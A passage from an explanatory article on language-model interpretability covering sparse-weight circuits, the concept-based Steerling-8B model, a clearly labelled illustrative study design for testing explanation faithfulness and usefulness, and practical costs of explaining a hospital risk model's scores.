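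The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and nine connections. One part detects that a quotation has opened and another records whether the mark was single or double. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end. For nested lists in code, the researchers found that the model estimates nesting depth by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. They predicted that a long enough list would dilute the average and make the model close the brackets wrongly. Long lists did cause this error, both in that model and in ordinary models of similar ability. A successful prediction about new inputs is better evidence for an explanation than a good score on the inputs used to find it.

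Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability, and they doubt that sparse models will ever match the most capable ones. They had trouble keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand took a researcher about a day, and they had chosen those three because they looked simple.

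### Language models with built-in concepts

A concept-based model makes its predictions through a layer of named concepts. In the strictest version, predictions depend only on those concepts, and the model performs worse because no list of concepts covers everything it needs. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes hybrid designs that add a second, unlabeled pathway to recover some of the lost performance.

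Steerling-8B, the model described in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, is the largest example here, with eight billion parameters. Its developer, Guide Labs, labelled more than a trillion tokens of text with a library of over 33,000 concepts. Just before the model chooses a word, it writes its internal state as a sum:

state = labelled concepts + unlabelled concepts + residual

The last step is linear, so the score of each possible word splits exactly into contributions from the three terms. This exactness applies only to that step. The split can show that "kidney failure" raised the score of the word "dialysis", but the billions of weights that detected kidney failure in the notes are as hard to interpret as those in any other model.

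Guide Labs measures how much of a word's score comes from concepts instead of the residual, and this share rose from 62 to 85 per cent during the main training run. But the measure also counts unlabelled concepts, which outnumber labelled ones three to one. If labelled concepts contributed 3 points to a word's score, unlabelled ones 5.5 and the residual 1.5, the share would be 85 per cent, though labelled concepts would account for only 30 per cent of the score. Removing the residual would have raised the share to 100 per cent, but Guide Labs kept it because the model lost too much ability without it.

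On average, Steerling-8B's benchmark results are within about 10 per cent of those of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. The models also differ in their training data and basic design, so this comparison can't show how much the concepts themselves reduce performance. Guide Labs made a cleaner comparison by training smaller models with and without the concept layer over a thousandfold range of computation. It reports that the layer shifts the scaling exponents, which describe how results change with computation, by a small fixed amount, and concludes that the performance loss doesn't grow with model size.

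This conclusion depends on which exponents shifted. If loss scales as computation to the power −0.050 in ordinary models and −0.048 in concept models, the performance gap widens as computation grows, even though the difference between the exponents is fixed. The gap would widen by only about 1.4 per cent for each thousandfold increase in computation, so it might be tolerable either way. All of these results are the developer's own.

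*The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) compares several concept-based designs on one shared network, which is the right way to isolate how much performance each design loses. Its models have only 5 to 10 million parameters, and its version of the Steerling design has 44 per cent more parameters than the plain model. In Steerling-8B, the concept layer makes up 4 per cent of the total. A loss of performance in the small models might therefore shrink in a large one.

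Building named concepts into a network's computation doesn't guarantee that they can be used to control its output. When Guide Labs tested Steerling-8B after the main training run, roughly a third of the less common concepts failed to activate however strongly the researchers pushed them. Describing the concept in the prompt gave a better balance of relevance and fluency than steering did. The main training run hadn't included this kind of intervention, so Guide Labs added short training phases to teach it. In a trial run, these phases improved steering and left benchmark results about the same.

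Built-in concepts make a model's explanations easier to compare over time. If the hospital retrains such a model with the same library, "kidney failure" has the same definition in January and June, so nobody has to match the labelled concepts between versions. The unlabelled concepts would still need matching. The June model might also detect kidney failure from different words, which the label wouldn't reveal.

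| Design | Largest scale reported | Cost | Still unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse models (Gao and colleagues) | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100 to 1,000 times the computation | Complex behaviour |
| Steerling-8B (Guide Labs) | 8 billion parameters | Results within about 10% of models trained with 2 to 16 times the computation | How the network detects each concept; unlabelled concepts; the residual |

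Researchers can also combine the two routes. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model beside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate the activations of each into those of the other. When they changed the sparse model's record of a quotation mark from double to single and translated the change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single mark. A second test, on colons in code, showed a weaker effect. Barez and colleagues describe another compromise, in which researchers further train an existing language model so that each attention head draws on only a few words. The model's performance stays close to the original's, but only the attention patterns become simpler.

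Barez and colleagues also draw a warning from an older design that made neurons compete so that each would specialise in one concept. Many did, but other information remained in the weak activations of the losing neurons, and a later step amplified it again. Making one part of a network readable may move the complexity elsewhere, so researchers have to test built-in explanations as strictly as any others.

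### One study of all three demands

Researchers could test faithfulness, consistency over time and usefulness together on a model when they already know what determines its outputs. The design below is an illustration, and its results are invented.

The researchers generate artificial patient records with ten yes-or-no entries. Each entry is independent of the others, so none can act as a backup. They train a network on one rule, which sets the risk at 60 per cent if staff ordered a lactate test overnight and 20 per cent if they did not. The rule is odd on purpose, because an explanation that only sounds medically sensible should fail. They then make two updates:

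- In the changed version, low oxygen replaces the lactate order in the rule.
- In the control version, the rule stays the same, but the network trains again on new records with a new seed.

A network trained on a rule may not have learned it, so the researchers flip each entry in turn, check that only the right one changes the output, and discard any network that fails. They then use each method to identify the entry that determined the score for the same 1,000 patients under all three versions. Faithfulness is the share of explanations that identify the entry in the rule. The researchers count an explanation as a missed change if it stays the same in the changed version, and as a false change if it differs in the control version.

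| Explanation method | Faithfulness, all versions | Missed changes | False changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always names the lactate order | 67% | 100% | 0% |
| Names an entry at random | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| Names the right entry 90% of the time, otherwise a random wrong one | 90% | 2% | 19% |

The first method would score highest on any measure of smoothness, but it is wrong about every patient in the changed version, which its average faithfulness obscures. The random method misses few changes only because it rarely gives the same explanation twice. The third method is the best of the three, but it reports a false change for nearly one patient in five. Its error rate of 10 per cent almost doubles because either of the two explanations being compared can be wrong.

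The last measurement requires human participants. They all study the same sample of patients with the model's scores, and one group also sees the explanations. Everyone then predicts whether the model will give new patients a high or low score, without seeing explanations, since these could reveal the answer. The prediction gain is the difference in accuracy between the two groups. A third group should see random explanations, to measure any gain that doesn't come from the explanations' content.

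Suppose the researchers expect 60 per cent accuracy without explanations and 70 per cent with them. They want an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If each person makes one prediction, they need:

people per group = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.65 × 0.35) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3)]² ÷ 0.1² ≈ 356

Here 0.65 is the average of the two accuracies, while 1.96 and 0.84 are values from the normal distribution that correspond to the significance level and the chance of detection, respectively. Detecting smaller gains requires far more people. A rise from 60 to 65 per cent would require about 1,470 in each group, and many of the gains in published experiments are smaller than five percentage points.

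Asking each person for several predictions reduces the number of people needed, but less than proportionally, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. With 20 predictions each, the number of people needed per group is 356 ÷ 20 × (1 + 19 × the correlation between a person's answers). That gives 35 people for a correlation of 0.05 and 86 for 0.2.

To test whether explanations help people adjust to an update, researchers need participants who already know the original version. They must then compare the gain from explanations in the changed version with the gain in the control version. A difference between two gains is harder to detect than a single gain. If explanations added ten points in one version and nothing in the other, detecting the difference would take about 730 people in each of four groups, with each person making one prediction.

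The design suits attributions better than circuits. Two networks can follow the same rule through different components, so a circuit that differs in the control version may still be correct. To test circuits, the researchers would have to plant the circuit as well as the rule. A rule with one entry is also much simpler than anything a hospital model learns. A method that fails to find it is probably not worth trying on patients, but one that succeeds still needs testing on correlated readings, longer rules and, eventually, a model that nobody designed.

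### Daily use

A hospital should store each explanation with everything needed to reproduce it: the model version, the record as the model received it, the comparison values, and the method's settings and random seed. It also has to keep the old model runnable. Otherwise, if an explanation in June differs from one in January, nobody can tell whether the model or the explanation method caused the difference.

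The hospital could adapt Swamy and colleagues' second proposal, comparing model snapshots, for this purpose. If it updates its model twice a year, it could set aside a day each time to run a fixed set of patient records through the old and new versions and compare the explanations.

Each explanation should also come with an estimate of its error. Swamy and colleagues note that most explanation methods applied after training have no measure of confidence. The hospital could rerun the method with several random seeds and comparison values and report that falling blood pressure contributed "between 9 and 12 of the 19 points". Researchers don't yet know whether that range would help doctors make better decisions. In the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, showing people the AI's confidence in its answers made no significant difference to their results.

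Computing time will limit all of this. A hospital that scores 500 patients every hour produces 12,000 scores a day. Swamy and colleagues report that explanations often take tens of minutes to compute. At ten minutes each, explaining every score would take 2,000 machine-hours a day, or 84 machines running continuously. A method that takes two seconds would need less than seven machine-hours a day, but 20 reruns to estimate the error would raise that to 133. The hospital could avoid most of this computation by explaining only the alerts and running its slowest and strictest tests only on a random sample of them.

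Studies with people are harder to make cheaper, and no hospital can recruit hundreds of doctors after every update. Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest a partial substitute, in which researchers first show that an automatic measure predicts how well people do a particular task with an explanation, then use that measure between studies. The hospital might find, for example, that doctors' decisions improve only when the rate of false changes is below 5 per cent, and check that rate at every update. It would still have to repeat the study with doctors from time to time, because the measure may not predict their performance with the updated model.
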